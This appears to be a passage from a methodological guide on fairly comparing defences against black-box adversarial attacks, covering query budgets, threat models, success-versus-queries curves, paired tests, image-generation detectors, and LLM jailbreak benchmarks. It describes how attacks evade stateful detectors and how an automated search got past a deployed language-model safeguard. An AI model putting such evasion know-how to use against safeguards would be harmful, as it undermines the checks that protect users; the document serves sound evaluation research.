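Money alone is often a weak limit. Feng and colleagues put the cost of the extra queries needed to get past stateful detectors at $1 to $18, including the queries used to adapt the attack. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, reports that an automated search succeeded against a deployed language-model safeguard with about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330, using accounts exempt from bans. Rate limits can hold back an attacker who can easily afford the queries. Feng and colleagues' adapted HopSkipJump averaged about 30,000 queries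 per image against the detector PIHA on ImageNet. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need about a month for each image.

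## How to match attack budgets when comparing defences

A query cap based on an attacker's costs makes a claim about one defence precise. Comparing two defences is harder because both must be tested the same way, so that any difference in the results comes from the defences themselves. Nobody can rank the three 2026 defences that disturb a classifier's scores from their own papers, because those papers use different query caps and networks.

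Brunner (2022), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, argues that systematic side-by-side tests are difficult partly because attacks are too unreliable and need too many queries. The thesis develops a more efficient attack and tests it on neural networks, older image-recognition methods, published defences and commercial services. Many of the defences did not increase robustness against it, though a few clearly helped. Running one strong attack on every defence removes a large source of unfairness, but several other conditions also have to match.

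### Fixing the threat model

Every defence in a comparison should face an attacker with the same goal, feedback, knowledge and perturbation budget. The goal alone can greatly change how many queries an attack needs. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed more than 20 times as many queries to produce a chosen label as to produce any wrong label.

The feedback an attacker receives can matter just as much. Suya and colleagues found that, with 10,000 queries, the best label-only targeted attack succeeded 20% of the time, while targeted attacks that read every score almost always succeeded. When a defence alters the scores, the feedback is part of the defence. Testers should keep what the undefended service returns the same across comparisons, and let the attacker use or ignore whatever each defended version returns.

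Differences in the attacker's knowledge are easy to overlook because they don't appear in a query count. Tashiro and colleagues proposed the ODS-RGF attack, which estimates the target's gradient along directions taken from surrogate models. They reported that it beat Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison and added their own version of Square Attack, which starts with a transfer attack using the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF.

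| Attack | Surrogates used | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | four | 100% | 117 |

With the surrogates, Square Attack needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF and succeeded more often, which overturned the published claim. Starting with a transfer attack was already a published idea when ODS-RGF appeared, so the original comparison could have included it.

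Comparisons of defences can go wrong in the same way if only one team attacks with surrogates. Even a shared set of surrogates can favour one defence, because undefended surrogates are of little help in attacking adversarially trained networks. The set should therefore include both undefended and adversarially trained surrogates.

The perturbation budget has to be the same for every defence, and it has to be one at which defences can differ. When Zheng and colleagues varied the $\ell_\infty$ budget, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255, but all except NES reached 100% at 32/255. Two defences tested at such a large budget might both fail completely, even if one were much better at 4/255. Testing at several budgets avoids the need to guess the right one.

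### Giving every defence an equally good attack

All the defences should be tested against attacks on the same inputs. Some images lie much further from the decision boundary than others, so a defence whose sample happens to include more of them will appear more robust. Using the same inputs also permits a more sensitive statistical test, described below.

Equal tuning means giving each defence the same number of trial runs to choose the attack's settings, on images outside the test set. Copying one set of settings to every defence is not equal tuning, because the settings will suit the network they were chosen on. They may not even suit a larger budget on the same network. Zheng and colleagues found that several transfer attacks that use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, worked best with 10 steps and worse with 50. After they adjusted the step size or periodically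 reset the momentum, the 50-step attacks came close to or beat the earlier 10-step results.

Each defence also needs an attack adapted to it. Adaptation raised success rates against one stateful detector from zero to over 80% under the same query cap. Averaging the results of repeated queries helps against random noise but wastes queries on a deterministic defence. Two adaptations can never be exactly equal in quality, but testers can check each adapted attack by running it on the undefended network. An adapted attack that does much worse there than the ordinary attack is too weak to support a claim about the defence. Testers should also run the ordinary attack against each defence, since some adaptations have turned out weaker.

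No single attack is best against every target. In the transfer tests by Suya and colleagues, the attack that did best in most settings lost to two others on one adversarially trained network. Testers should therefore run several attacks and count an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 inputs and another breaks 45, with 30 broken by both. Together they break 65, so robust accuracy is 35%, whereas the better attack alone would give 50%.

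Combining attacks uses more queries than running one. If three attacks each have a budget of 10,000 queries, an attacker who doesn't know in advance which one will work may need 30,000 for one input. The combined result is a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but the query budget to report with it is 30,000.

Repeated runs of a randomised attack also count towards its budget. If each run has an independent 20% chance of breaking an image, five runs break it with probability $1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$. A defence tested with one run would therefore look much better than an identical one tested with five. Testers should give both defences the same number of runs, and report the average success rate per run separately from the share of images that at least one run broke.

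Testing randomised defences also requires repeated checks of the final image. Suppose a defence's noise makes the classifier mislabel an unchanged image on 1% of queries. After 100 queries, the chance of at least one wrong label is 63%, even without an attack. After an attack, testers can classify each supposed adversarial example many times and count it only if the wrong label appears in, say, more than half of the answers. They should set that threshold before the test and use it for every defence.

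### Clean accuracy and false alarms

A defence can lower the attack success rate by misclassifying more images before the attack starts. Suppose classifier A labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the attack succeeds on 475 of them, while classifier B labels 800 correctly and the attack succeeds on 360. The attack success rate is lower for B (45%) than for A (50%), but A has higher robust accuracy because it still classifies 475 images correctly after the attack, compared with 440 for B.

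Many defences have a setting, such as the amount of noise, that trades clean accuracy for resistance to attack. If two defences are compared at arbitrary settings, the result mostly reflects those settings. It is better to adjust both until their clean accuracy is about the same, then attack them. If that isn't possible, testers can plot robust accuracy against clean accuracy at several settings of each defence.

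When comparing detectors, testers should also match false-alarm rates, because a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs can catch more attacks than one that rejects 0.1%, even if it is no better at distinguishing attacks from ordinary inputs. They should set each detector's threshold on clean data and keep it fixed during the attack. The clean data should resemble real traffic, because near-identical camera stills can set off many more false alarms than unrelated photographs.

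### Why average query counts mislead

Suppose attack X succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs at a mean of 200 queries. Attack Y succeeds on the same 60 at the same cost, and on 35 more at a mean of 2,100. Y does everything X does and more, but its mean over successful runs is

$$\frac{60 \times 200 + 35 \times 2{,}100}{95} = 900$$

so a table of mean queries would make X look more than four times as efficient. The figure for X leaves out the 40 inputs on which X failed, and these include all the inputs that raise Y's average.

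One remedy is to charge each failure the full cap. With a cap of 10,000 queries, the means over all 100 inputs become

$$X: \; \frac{60 \times 200 + 40 \times 10{,}000}{100} = 4{,}120 \qquad Y: \; \frac{60 \times 200 + 35 \times 2{,}100 + 5 \times 10{,}000}{100} = 1{,}355$$

and Y comes out ahead, as it should.

Counting queries only over successful runs can also make a weak defence look strong. Suppose one attack produces X's results against defence A and Y's results against defence B. B then seems to require 900 queries and A only 200, but the attack succeeds on 95 inputs against B and 60 against A.

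Dividing the mean number of queries by the success rate doesn't necessarily help. Zheng and colleagues use this ratio to measure how hard a network is to attack. If the mean covers only successful runs, the ratio is $200/0.60 \approx 333$ for X and $900/0.95 \approx 947$ for Y, which still favours the wrong attack.

Charging failures the full cap has a drawback of its own, because the result depends on the cap. If $S(q)$ is the share of inputs broken within $q$ queries and $Q$ is the cap, the charged mean equals

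$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} \left(1 - S(q)\right)$$

This holds because each input adds one query to the total for every step at which the attack has not yet broken it. On a success-versus-queries curve, the total is the area above the curve up to the cap. If the cap were raised to 100,000 and neither attack broke any more inputs, the mean would rise to 40,120 for X and 5,855 for Y, and the ratio between the means would grow from about 3 to about 7.

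Medians also hide differences between attacks. If X needs exactly 200 queries for each of its 60 successes, the median over all 100 inputs is 200 for both X and Y, because each has succeeded on more than half of the inputs by then. In the full curves of success rate against query count, both attacks reach 60% at 200 queries, then X stays there while Y climbs to 95%.

The start of the curve also shows how often an attack succeeds before it receives any feedback that a defence could distort. In a test by Suya and colleagues, Square Attack's first query fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images.

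### Rankings that change with the budget

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, August 2026) sets out a protocol of this kind for attacks that try to make a language model answer harmful requests. Every attack gets the same maximum number of calls to the target model for each request. Each generated answer counts as one call, even if several arrive in a single batch. The test stops at the first answer that a judging model counts as a success, and a request on which the attack never succeeds uses the full budget. The protocol reports the success rate at every budget up to the maximum.

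He and colleagues chose calls to the target as the budget because every black-box attack has to make them, services restrict them and testers can count them exactly, whereas testers can only estimate how much computation a closed model uses. Some attacks also call a second language model to help write the prompts, and the protocol counts those calls separately. For each attack, it records the smallest number of target calls at which the attack reaches a given success rate, such as 60%, and the average number of helper calls used by then. One attack is clearly more efficient than another only if it uses fewer of one kind of call and no more of the other.

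The ranking of two attacks depended on the call budget. On 200 requests to one model, the first attack succeeded more often at 5 calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but the second succeeded more often at 100 calls (96.0% against 91.5%). Two papers could have reached opposite conclusions from the same data if each had reported only one of these budgets.

Average calls did not show which attack was better, even when each failure counted as the full 100 calls. The attack with the early lead averaged 16.2 calls and the other averaged 27.4. The first had the smaller area above its curve because it succeeded sooner on most requests, but the second eventually succeeded on more of them. The better choice depends on whether the attacker can make only a few calls or a hundred.

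### Intervals and paired tests

Part of this reversal could be due to chance. If we treat the two success rates as independent samples of 200 requests, the 95% interval for the lead at 5 calls is about 7 to 27 percentage points, so this lead is clear. The interval for the opposite lead at 100 calls is about −0.2 to 9.2 points, which just includes zero.

Both attacks were tested on the same requests, however, so a paired test is more appropriate. It uses only the requests on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. At 100 calls, the two attacks failed on 17 and 8 requests. If the 8 were all among the 17, the attacks differed on 9 requests, all in favour of the same attack, and an exact test gives a p-value of 0.004. If the two sets of failures did not overlap, the attacks differed on 25 requests, split 17 to 8, and the p-value is 0.11. The published success rates are the same in both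 cases, so readers need the result for each request to know which applies.

Pairing works in the same way for defences. In an invented test, two defences classify the same 200 images correctly before the attack. The attack then breaks 84 images under defence A and 70 under defence B:

| | B broken | B survives |
|---|---|---|
| A broken | 65 | 19 |
| A survives | 5 | 111 |

A's attack success rate is 7 percentage points higher. Treated as independent samples, the results give a 95% interval from −2.5 to 16.5 points, which leaves it unclear which defence is better. The paired calculation uses the 24 images on which the outcomes differ:

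$$\frac{19 - 5}{200} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{24 - 14^2/200}}{200} \approx 7.0 \pm 4.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

This interval runs from 2.3 to 11.7 points and excludes zero. The paired test is more sensitive because images that are easy or hard under both defences no longer add noise to the comparison.

These intervals account only for the choice of images, not for a poorly adapted attack, which could bias the result by far more than 5 points however many images the testers use. When the attack or the defence is random, testers need repeated runs to measure how much the result varies. Five runs on the same 200 images still count as 200 images, not 1,000, so the calculation should first combine the runs for each image.

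### Choosing the cap

The simplest rule is to give every attack the same query cap. This prevents one team from stopping at 500 queries while another continues to 5,000, but the cap still has to be chosen. Papers often use 10,000, a round number that isn't based on how many queries an attacker could make. Attacks may also differ in how much of the cap they can use. For example, one that tries a fixed list of eight prompts can't improve after the eighth, whether the cap is 20 or 100.

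Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates stop rising. This is the better rule for a claim about the classifier itself, because it brings the measured robust accuracy closer to the true value. Testers need to define in advance when a success rate has stopped rising. One reasonable test is to double the query cap and count how many more inputs the attack fools. If 60 inputs had survived the original cap and the attack still fools none of them, up to about 5% of such inputs could still be vulnerable to the extra queries, at 95% confidence.

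A flat curve of attack success against query count can mean that the defence is robust, but a stalled attack produces one too. Before treating the result as robustness, testers should restart the attack from new points and try a different method on the inputs that are still classified correctly.

A cap based on realistic cost suits a claim about a particular service, but it may allow a different number of queries for each defence. If one service closes accounts after seven flagged queries and another never does, an attacker with the same money and accounts can send far fewer queries to the first. The comparison should therefore match the attacker's resources and derive the query caps from them. However, prices and rules change, so a result expressed only in dollars soon goes out of date.

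Testers rarely have to choose only one of these caps. They can run every attack to a high common limit, record the query at which it first succeeds on each input, and mark on the curve the number of queries a realistic attacker could make. Some attacks use steps that depend on the cap, as Square Attack does with its patch sizes, so the lower cap may need a separate run. Results at the high limit support a claim about the classifier, while results at the marked point support a claim about the service.

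### Defences that only slow attacks

Equal caps can seem to favour defences that only slow attacks. A defence that makes every attack take ten times as long removes no adversarial examples, but it will look robust if the test stops early enough. The invented attack success rates below compare it with a defence that removes the adversarial examples for a third of the vulnerable inputs without slowing the search.

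| Query cap | No defence | Tenfold delay | Fewer adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 95% | 95% | 63% |

At 1,000 queries the delaying defence looks better. At 10,000 the two are tied, and at 100,000 the defence that fully protects some inputs is much better. If $S_0(q)$ is the success rate without a defence, a delay by a factor of $k$ gives $S_0(q/k)$, which moves the curve to the right. Protecting a share $r$ of the vulnerable inputs gives $(1 - r)\,S_0(q)$, which lowers the whole curve, including its final level.

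The objection is right about results at a single query cap, but unequal caps would not solve the problem. Giving ten times as many queries to the attacker facing the delaying defence would assume that the defence only delays attacks, which is what the test is meant to determine. Raising the cap equally for both defences reveals the difference without that assumption.

Delaying an attack can still be useful when queries are limited. If the service in the table enforces a limit of 1,000 queries, the delaying defence cuts the attacker's success rate from 60% to 30%. However, the defence's developers need to show that the delay persists against adapted attacks, because a change of method may undo it without extra queries.

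### Detectors of generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images classify each image as real or generated, and an attacker usually wants a generated image to pass as real. Two recent evaluations gave the attacker very different budgets.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) provides a test set of 216,000 adversarial images. Each of 4,800 real and 19,200 generated images was altered with three attacks, each at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. The attacks raised the average loss across seven detectors. A tester runs a new detector on the finished images, so the benchmark measures transfer, and the attacks don't use the new detector's answers to search for adversarial images.

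RAID matches several conditions well, since every detector faces the same images, the same perturbations and an attacker with the same seven surrogates. However, adversarial images transfer better between similar networks, so a detector that resembles one of the seven faces a stronger attack than one with an unusual design. Eddoubi and colleagues describe the benchmark as a necessary but not sufficient test. A detector that fails isn't robust, but a good score doesn't show how the detector would do against an attacker who can query it.

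False alarms need particular attention here because each of the three attacks produced 57,600 altered images from generated originals and only 14,400 from real ones. A detector that labelled everything as generated would therefore be right on 80% of them. Reporting results separately for the two groups would reveal its false alarms on the real images.

The detectors also differed before any attack. Eddoubi and colleagues measured how well each one ranked generated images above real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One published detector scored 0.46 on their clean images and 0.99 after they retrained it. Even among the seven detectors they used as surrogates, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Accuracy after the attack would reflect these initial differences as well as differences in robustness.

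In *TIGA* (July 2026), Du, Bao and colleagues tested four detectors of generated faces with query-based and transfer attacks. Each detector had at least 95% accuracy on clean images, so the starting points were similar. The attacks shared a perturbation budget of 16/255. SimBA, Square Attack, BruSLe and R²BA each had 1,000 queries per image. R²BA searches over ordinary edits such as blur and compression. Two gradient attacks, fast gradient sign and projected gradient descent, sent no queries and transferred images built on a single surrogate detector. The table gives attack success rates.

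| Attack | Queries | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | none | 86.6% | 99.9% | 91.1% | 96.4% |
| Projected gradient descent | none | 28.2% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 94.4% |
| SimBA | 1,000 | 78.6% | 84.3% | 68.7% | 51.9% |
| BruSLe | 1,000 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 89.1% |
| R²BA | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% |
| Square Attack | 1,000 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

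The choice of attack determines which detector looks most robust. Under transferred projected gradient descent, ResNet-50 is by far the most robust and Swin the least, but under SimBA, Swin is the most robust. When each detector faces the attack that is strongest against it, all four fail on at least 99.9% of images. The test therefore can't rank the detectors at this perturbation budget, though it might at a smaller one.

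SimBA's figures may be lower because Du and colleagues also capped the query attacks at 20 iterations. If each SimBA iteration tries one proposed change in both directions, the attack could have used at most 40 of its 1,000 queries.

Du and colleagues used the comparison to support their own new attack, which succeeded on every image. It alters the image while a diffusion model is generating it. At its default settings, it measures 10 directions with two queries each at each of the 50 generation steps, for a total of 1,000 queries, the same as its rivals. But it also uses gradients from three surrogate detectors, which the query attacks in the table did not have. The comparison therefore matches queries but not the attacker's knowledge, like the one Suya and colleagues overturned. The perturbation budgets are also hard to equate, because the rivals change a finished image within a pixel limit,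 whereas the new attack shapes the image as it forms.

Du and colleagues then passed the images to five other detectors and reported how many each one classified as real. One of the five classified 90.6% of the generated images as real before they were altered and 92.4% after Square Attack on the DeiT detector, so the attack added less than 2 percentage points. For another detector, the figure fell from 22.1% to 0.7%, so the attack on DeiT made the images easier for that detector to catch. Evasion rates like these are meaningful only when compared with the rate for unaltered images.

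A tester could combine the two approaches by sending each detector the relevant RAID image as the first query, then starting Square Attack from that image if the detector still classifies it as generated. The test would use the same surrogates, $\ell_\infty$ limit and query cap for every detector, and set each threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on real images. The first point on the success-versus-queries curve would measure transfer, and the rest would show how much an attacker gains from further queries.
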